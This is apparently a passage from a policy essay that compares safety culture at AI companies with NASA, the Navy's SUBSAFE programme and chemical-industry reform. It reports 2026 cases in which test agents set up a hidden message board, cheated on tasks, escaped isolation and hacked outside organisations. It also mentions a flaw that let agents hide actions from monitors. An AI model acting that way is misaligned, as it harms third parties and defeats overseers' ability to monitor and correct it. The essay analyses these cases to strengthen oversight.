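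Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind normalized deviance and find all of them in AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. For example, when a model passes its tests and its release causes no disaster, the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. This makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even if it is much more capable. They compare oversight of AI companies to that of Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

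They also argue that AI companies are in a worse position than NASA, because NASA at least had mature procedures to drift away from, while in AI whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. This may be true, but it makes Vaughan's term harder to apply, since people can't depart from a standard that doesn't exist yet. Their evidence from inside the companies is also thin, consisting mostly of public statements by departing staff, published policies and other scholars' arguments. They concede that all of it is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

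### What OpenAI staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The incident behind the Alabama subpoena is better evidence because it has dates. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents in the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they shared information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give most of the following timeline:

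| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to agents using the board | Decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
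| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Did not yet connect the break-in with OpenAI's agents |
| 19–20 July | Another alert exposed the agents' activity | Began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents were responsible | Told the public |

The repair in early July wiped the message board as a side effect. The agents had rebuilt it by 8 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face began three days later. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

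This is good evidence of structural secrecy. The team that saw the board in May had information that the people handling the July outage needed, and OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid it. The response to the outage also resembles NASA's response to foam strikes. Staff fixed the broken service and resumed work, just as NASA repaired foam-damaged tiles between flights, although in both cases the damage was a sign of a larger problem.

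The OpenAI incident is weaker evidence of normalization. Staff may have let the test continue on 27 June because they had seen so much odd behaviour from agents that this alert seemed ordinary. They may also not have known what the other team saw in May, or have misjudged the alert. The Rogers Commission could usually tell such explanations apart because NASA's engineers had written down why they accepted each new kind of damage. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong forum commentary, criticizes the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

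The outside investigation could not fill this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They studied the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's, and OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 7–13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The May sighting and the June alert, which matter most for judging normalization, both came before that period.

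Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a test that a contractor was running. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped their test environments, acted against users' intentions or faked results.

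The totals have grown since. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) quotes a September Axios report that the companies were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These totals depend partly on how hard companies look and what they count, so a rise may mean that companies are taking the problem more seriously. Even so, the totals make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a freak event.

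### Competitors and the promise to pause

The strongest evidence of production pressure comes from Anthropic, which has presented itself as unusually careful. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies later imitated it. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready.

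Anthropic dropped that promise in a rewrite on 24 February 2026. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Companies rarely admit so openly that competition affected their safety policy.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a less obvious change. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This resembles a reversed burden of proof, since the more cautious course now needs special justification. Anthropic also now only recommends several measures to the whole industry, including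 protection against attempts by governments to steal its models.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the rewrite. Its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it thought no company could meet some of the strictest security standards on its own.

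The rewrite did not weaken any existing safeguard either. Anthropic kept the stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had activated in May 2025, and it began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They argue that a company that expects to break a promise should drop it openly, since otherwise it has an incentive to deny that its models have reached the next level. They also note that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

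Competition clearly shaped the policy, but there is no evidence that the rewrite has made any released model less safe. Openness is only a partial defence, because NASA also waived its rule on backup seals in writing and gave its reasons.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

The best evidence against production pressure is that AI companies paused work when doing so was expensive. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved resources to safety. Anthropic then paused some training too, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that on 12 September the chief executives of both companies called for AI development to slow down, and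 that OpenAI was planning to delay its stock market listing.

Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to release, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

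NASA has a worse record than OpenAI of stopping after early warnings. It kept flying the shuttle after O-ring erosion in 1985 and after the foam strike in October 2002. OpenAI stopped after incidents in which nobody was reported to have been physically hurt.

But the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Astra could be safer than GPT-6.1, so its quick release doesn't prove that OpenAI gave in to pressure, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is safer. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from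 being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued.

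The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. The timing is weak evidence of whether the company cynically waited for investors' money before it slowed down, because it now also had shareholders who could punish it for delay.

OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and it called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. By its own account, then, the company faces competitive pressure, although this did not prevent the pause.

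### Learning or drift? Five policy changes

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. If it is learning, its policy changes should follow new safety information. If deviance is becoming normal, the changes should follow competitive events, and its rules should become more permissive over time. They had not yet run this test, but it can be tried on five changes with known dates:

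| Date | Change | Direction | What came before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic made it easier to weaken its safeguards if a rival's were weaker | Looser | No single event, but the change was about rivals | Drift |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and added risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Ambiguous tests, little regulation, fast-moving rivals | Mixed |
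| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI announced compulsory monitoring and new rules for stopping tests | Stricter | The Hugging Face attack | Learning |
| 1 October 2026 | OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked | Stricter | The September incident | Learning |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training and added the 14-day wait | Stricter | No incident, by its own account | Unclear |

The first change made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions. The original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that the second version allowed it if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also make the case for regulation to the US government.

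Two changes count as learning, one as drift, and two could go either way. Even if both doubtful cases counted as learning, that would make four out of five, and five coin tosses give at least four heads about 19% of the time. The changes are also less independent than coin tosses, because three came within about four months of a single attack. The sample includes only two companies and only changes that got publicity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so even one company's record offers eight revisions to compare. AI companies also release models so often that almost any policy change follows some competitive event.

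The table does suggest a more limited pattern. The companies tightened their day-to-day practice after incidents, while Anthropic loosened its promises about future models because of its rivals. A company could do both at once, so learning from incidents may not rule out drift.

Challenger also shows a weakness in the test. Mulloy's 1985 launch constraint was a stricter rule that followed new safety information, so it would have counted as learning under the test, even though he then waived it before every flight. OpenAI's new rules could have the same weakness. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule will achieve little if they learn to call most alerts false. A record of how often they stop a run and how often they find a reason to continue would be useful, but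 no outsider has one yet.

### Staff who left and staff who objected

The most quoted critics of safety culture at AI companies are three former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike, who led its work on keeping very advanced AI under control, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo resigned the month before because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Barkett and colleagues think several such accounts describe standards eroding as release after release caused no visible harm.

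Their testimony matters because they saw decisions that outsiders did not. But dissatisfied people are more likely to resign and speak out, and these three all left the same company, two years before the Hugging Face attack. Saunders's statement is the most useful of the three because it is about a specific weakness that someone could have checked.

The July incident is better evidence, because safety culture shows in what people do. OpenAI was already using software on many training runs to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is uncomfortably close to Bhopal, where the plant's scrubber was on standby. OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards, since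 the test couldn't measure the hacking ability of a model that refused to hack, but it could still have monitored the models.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose an earlier incident, in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). In July, Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asked OpenAI for far more detail about the Hugging Face attack "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its detailed report a month later, after 15 state attorneys general had also asked for more information.

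The strongest evidence on the other side is KTVU's report that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections, theirs worked. A single case does not show how often objections work, and outsiders rarely hear about the ones management overrules.

Staff have also been willing to talk to reporters. In November, more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios, and employees said that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control, according to Exame. Before Columbia was lost, by contrast, Rocha wrote an angry email but never sent it. Talking to reporters can mean that complaints inside a company have no effect, but the companies were at least discussing whether to keep some future models from the public.

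Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI safety know much more about organisational risk than NASA did at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness does not help much if the organisation stays the same. OpenAI in 2026 fits both points. The company had good monitoring tools and people who knew the danger, but it had not connected either to the tests that needed them.

### Who takes the blame when there is no operator?

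The clearest AI-related case of blame falling on a frontline operator involves a self-driving car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Uber test car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named the failure of the car's operator, Vasquez, to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against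 Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over it. Vasquez is an imperfect example, because she could have watched the road and braked. Like the supervisor at Bhopal who put off looking for a leak, she made a bad choice in a system that other people had made dangerous, and it was unfair that the courts punished only her.

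In the 2026 incidents, the agents acted without a person approving each step. The companies have not publicly blamed any named employee, and explanations have centred on misconfigurations, a contractor and "rogue" AI.

Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during tests by Irregular, a security company, had given Meta's model access to the internet. This explains how the model could reach real systems, but not why one wrong setting was enough, why nobody noticed in time, or who at Meta was supposed to check the contractor's work. Meta also needs to explain why its model hacked a real target once it could.

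Misconfiguration is also a poor place to stop looking for causes, because it keeps happening. OpenAI's September incident began with a configuration error too. The Tribune reports that when the company later had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, the agents found more misconfigurations and previously unknown software flaws. Correcting each setting is necessary, just as someone at Bhopal needed to insert the slip blind. But if errors are this common, the systemic causes are whatever keeps producing them and a design that lets one error do so much harm.

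"Rogue", which headline writers used for the Hugging Face attack, may be the most misleading of these explanations, because it suggests that the models simply turned bad. OpenAI describes several conditions that people had created. Before the attack, its models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Axios adds that during an earlier training run, some models had received rewards after getting round their restrictions, which can reinforce that behaviour.

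In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. This is the strongest evidence against the label "rogue", because setting up the test was a decision at the blunt end. The model still matters, since even a small tendency is dangerous when a company runs thousands of agents. Some agents also refused to join the attack, so the conditions did not fully determine how agents behaved.

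OpenAI's own explanation is much better than the headlines. It covers training, impossible tasks, missing monitors and slow escalation, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the attack a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as much as of security. But OpenAI mostly leaves out its managers. It does not explain who decided to run the tests without monitoring, or whether anyone was in a hurry to finish them. Protecting junior staff from public blame is fair, but leaving out managers' decisions also protects those at the blunt end.

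OpenAI seems to have been unsure how much fault to admit. On 26 August, it wrote in a technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post that they "should have". Its new procedures include clearer rules about who can stop a run. If the rules were unclear in June, managers should have clarified them for the on-call staff who let the test continue.

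## Reforms after the disasters and their counterparts in AI

After a disaster, investigators usually recommend giving real power over safety to someone other than the managers who have a schedule to keep. OpenAI's new rules about who can stop a test are a small version of this reform. NASA, the US Navy and American chemical regulators have all tried it, with mixed results. The results depended mostly on who could stop a launch, who paid the people checking it, and whether those people had to prove it was dangerous or the managers had to prove it was safe.

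### NASA's second attempt at independence

The safety office that NASA set up after Challenger lacked the independence and direct authority that the Rogers Commission had asked for. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, warned that NASA's safety staff got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. This was still true in 2003, when one manager at the Johnson Space Center held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and so was partly checking his own work.

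In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation suggested requiring three "keys" to certify a flight. An independent safety body would hold one of them, but Columbia flew without any such arrangement.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. The shuttle programme had made that decision itself after the foam strike of October 2002, with a launch date approaching.

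NASA first copied the Navy by giving named engineers written authority over particular technical areas. It later moved this authority to the engineering and safety organisations at its centres, which could appeal a dispute with a programme as far as NASA's administrator.

The shuttle returned to flight in July 2005. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the launch. Discovery's tank then shed a large piece of foam from a different area, but the foam missed the orbiter. This was an embarrassing engineering failure after more than two years of work, but NASA responded much better than it had in 2002. New cameras recorded the foam coming off, the crew inspected the heat shield in orbit, and NASA stopped flying again to redesign the tank rather than schedule the next flight with the problem unresolved.

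The new arrangements faced a harder test in June 2006. Bryan O'Connor, still NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, recorded a "no-go" for the next launch because they worried about foam on another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the space station until a rescue. O'Connor and Scolese accepted his decision and did not appeal, and the flight went well.

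The safety chief still could not stop a launch, but he could put his objection on the record and make the head of the agency answer it. That was a real improvement on the Challenger teleconference, when the engineers' objection never reached the people at the top. The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of how much the reforms achieved. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of that was about two in three.

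### SUBSAFE and the loss of USS Scorpion

The Board's main model was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, contains the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the sea. At its last overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the inspections would not delay the vessel. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints in total. One or more of them probably failed. Salt water then shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

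The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. It has a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Three separate offices at headquarters share the work:

- Programme managers look after cost and schedule, and must comply with the safety requirements.
- The technical authority sets those requirements and decides on any waiver.
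- A safety and quality office audits everyone who does the work, including contractors and headquarters.

Before a submarine goes to sea, a certifying official has to verify that the offices involved agree and review any dissent. The decision depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning signed records of each weld, test and part. If the records are missing, the Navy can't certify the submarine, however good the work was.

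SUBSAFE's rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers wanted. On the night before the Challenger launch, the lack of full-size tests in such cold counted against the people who wanted to wait, whereas under SUBSAFE's rule it would have been a reason not to launch.

The usual evidence that SUBSAFE works is a statement by NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for the programme, that no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever been lost. But USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, five years after the programme began, and accounts of the loss differ.

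*Reflections on safety* and Sullivan agree that Scorpion was not certified under SUBSAFE, but they disagree about whether this mattered. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1999), a Navy memo from April 1968, the month before the loss, projected that full certification would not come until 1974. When the Navy needed a submarine urgently, it sometimes deferred part of the safety work and limited how deep the vessel could dive in the meantime. Scorpion began a "Reduced Availability" overhaul in February 1967. *Reflections on safety* attributes the loss to the missing certification, which it traces to schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new programme. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

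Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so neither claim can be settled. The record does show that the Navy's statement is true but flattering, because the programme's count leaves out a submarine whose safety work the Navy had put off.

The wider figures still favour SUBSAFE. Sullivan said that the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and had lost only Scorpion since. That baseline is a little unfair because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost three, about one every six years. At that rate, it would have expected to lose six or seven more in the forty years before Sullivan testified, with only about a 1% chance of losing one or none. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though some of it must have come from better submarines.

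SUBSAFE has also drifted. The Navy ordered a review in 1984, and audits over the next few years found that past success had made people complacent and that they treated standards as goals rather than requirements. The loss of Challenger made the review more urgent. The Navy had set up the safety and quality office as an independent organisation only in September 1985, so SUBSAFE went more than twenty years without a feature that outsiders now admire. A good structure did not prevent normalization of deviance, but it helped the Navy find it before another submarine sank.

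In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues call SUBSAFE astoundingly successful but doubt that another organisation could simply copy it. SUBSAFE guards against one hazard, and a flooded submarine can't carry out any mission, so safety rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals. The Navy also has a strict chain of command and no competitors that could put it out of business. An AI company has many hazards and several competitors. The separate authority over waivers and the rule about missing evidence are most likely to carry over, since neither requires there to be only one hazard. An AI company could apply both to a particular danger, such as agents escaping from a test.

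When Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon, early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget, which helps answer the obvious objection that safety reforms cost too much. Trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone, and made safety much worse. The simulation is only moderate evidence because the people who ran it advocate the approach, but managers at NASA found it persuasive.

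Real launches also provide some evidence that independent checks reduce failures. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in a formal letter that each is ready. The Columbia investigators reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as the value of the satellites and the money spent on each launch, so the check may explain only part of the gap.

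### Disclosure and investigation after Bhopal

The reforms in the chemical industry came from outside the companies. In 1986, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires plants to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they hold, so that police can avoid directing people through a gas cloud during a leak. Many plants must also report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures.

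According to the Environmental Protection Agency, releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Companies estimated their own figures, and other regulations also tightened in those years, so the law can't be credited with the whole decline. The figures also mostly measure routine pollution, and a plant can cut its everyday emissions without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

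To prevent catastrophes, the 1992 process-safety rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that hold large amounts of listed chemicals to analyse their hazards, keep safety equipment working and review the effects of a change before making it. At Bhopal, such a review should have caught the new way of moving MIC and the decision to turn off the refrigeration. Companies must also investigate near misses, meaning incidents that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release.

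Congress created the third reform, the Chemical Safety Board, in 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998. It investigates accidents, publishes its findings and makes recommendations. By design, it can't fine anyone or shut a plant, because people may talk more freely to an investigator who is not also building a case against them. No equivalent body investigated Bhopal. Instead, the company and the Indian government, which both had money at stake, investigated each other's version of events.

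These reforms have not ended serious accidents. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers at a site that the process-safety rule covered. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had carried out very few thorough process-safety inspections before the explosion. In 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The rule was good, but it failed to prevent the first explosion because it was hardly enforced, and the second because ammonium nitrate was not on its list of chemicals. It is hard to say how many accidents the rule prevented, because we cannot observe how the chemical industry would have fared without it.

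The board is also less secure than it looks. Its investigators don't rely on the chemical industry for money, but they depend on Congress and the president, and in 2025 the White House proposed closing the board.

### Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for outside checks on AI. It proposes that independent auditors get secure access to a developer's confidential information, verify its safety claims and publish their conclusions. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. This broad scope would have been useful in July 2026, when the danger came from a test inside OpenAI rather than a released product.

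One paper on auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second involves more access and fewer assumptions, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, no one can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

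Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, which could happen within days of a change to a model. This is sensible because an AI company may change its models, tools and monitoring several times between audits. The Navy has a milder form of this problem, since a submarine's hull stays much the same between overhauls and the Navy controls any work on it.

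The paper acknowledges the risk that auditors will depend financially on the companies they assess. At present, a developer can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an outside assessment that uses its confidential information. The paper proposes standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an official body to check the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a professional interest in more audits, but these proposals would also constrain their employers.

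The recommended incentives for getting companies to cooperate are mainly insurance and government purchasing. Neither gives an auditor the power to stop the release of an AI model. A company could lose customers over a bad report, much as published pollution figures embarrassed chemical firms, but only if the report comes out in time.

Embedded evaluators would have better access. According to the news agency ANI, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is there every week could have learned about the message board in May, which two METR researchers on a six-day visit in August could not do. But safety representatives were also in the room during Columbia's flight, and evaluators are in much the same position unless the company gives them a vote on releases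 or at least a right to publish. If the company pays them and can ask them to leave, their position is worse than O'Connor's in 2006.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has similar limits. The Associated Press reported that six companies agreed to a voluntary accord that includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Each company therefore still decides whether to launch, and its auditor works for a client that can withdraw. The accord may still be useful if safety staff report directly to the board committees, bypassing managers who have a launch date to meet.

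Illinois requires audits by law, so developers cannot opt out of them. But a legal requirement does not by itself make an auditor independent. Auditors know that a developer who chooses and pays its own auditor can look for one who asks few questions.

Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical about audits in general. They class model-focused auditing and documentation among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that organisations perform without checking whether they lead to safer outcomes. NASA's flight reviews are a fair example of the danger, because they documented the O-rings at length and approved every launch. Kroll and colleagues prefer senior safety roles, traceable responsibilities and honest self-examination after near misses. Brundage and colleagues try to address part of this criticism by auditing the organisation as well as its models. It is still unknown whether their audits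 would reduce accidents, and an early trial should measure how often an audit changed a decision.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As passed, the act defined four kinds of critical incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

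The California definition is narrower than the 1992 chemical rule, which covers events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophe. Most of the 2026 incidents at AI companies hurt nobody, and it isn't clear that the definition would cover them. If a company doesn't have to report a near miss, other companies can't learn from it. A broader definition would produce many trivial reports, and regulators could stop reading them carefully, but a short form for near misses seems worth that risk.

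The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Like the other law, it defines these incidents by the harm they cause. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to file a first report. The attack on Hugging Face looks like that sort of breach. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. This is the strongest power to stop a model in either law, although developers do not need approval before releasing one.

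California and the EU both protect whistleblowers. California's protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass their reports to directors at least quarterly. The EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. These rules would have helped someone like Saunders, who knew about a specific security weakness at OpenAI.

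They would probably have done less for Rodney Rocha. NASA already had an anonymous safety reporting system in 2003. Rocha told investigators that he never sent his email about the cancelled request for images because he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme deals with this more directly by making managers responsible for finding objections. If nobody dissents, the managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves. Under that rule, the Marshall manager who asked whether anyone disagreed with launching Challenger, and heard no objection, would have had to examine the case for launching himself.

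### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Unlike these reporting rules, a safety case requires a developer to show in advance that a model is safe. This is the main attraction of OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases.

The British offshore oil industry has used safety cases since the early 1990s. In 1988, fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. New rules then barred operators from running a platform until the regulator had accepted their safety case. The operator pays for the regulator's time but can't choose a different regulator, which suggests that who chooses the checker matters more than who pays.

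| Arrangement | Who can stop a launch or operation | Who pays the checker | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA before Columbia | Programme managers | Largely the programme | In practice, whoever objected |
| NASA after Columbia | The administrator, if a dispute gets that far | NASA, separately from the programme | The programme, if it wants a waiver |
| SUBSAFE | The certifying official | The Navy, separately from the programme | Those who want to sail |
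| British offshore safety cases | The regulator | The operator, through fees | The operator |
| California's AI law | The developer | The state | The state, if it alleges a violation |
| EU AI Act | The developer at first, then the Commission | Public funds for the regulator | The developer on its risk assessment, the Commission if it restricts a model |

A safety case can still be bad. In 2006, a British air force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although its operators had recently completed a safety case for it. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. NASA made the same mistake with foam, and in the Nimrod's case the document gave the assumption more authority.

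For AI, much therefore depends on who has to accept the safety case. The developer's own executives would be judging an argument written by their staff for a launch they want. An outside body with the power to refuse would put the burden of proof on the developer in practice. It would also need enough expertise to spot a weak argument, and Anthropic's experience with its biology tests suggests that even the developer may be unable to show that a risk is either low or high. A strict regulator would refuse a model whose risk was unclear, which would be a serious loss if the model was in fact safe. People who support safety cases should acknowledge that putting the burden on the developer can lead to such losses.

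### Can anyone install a safety culture?

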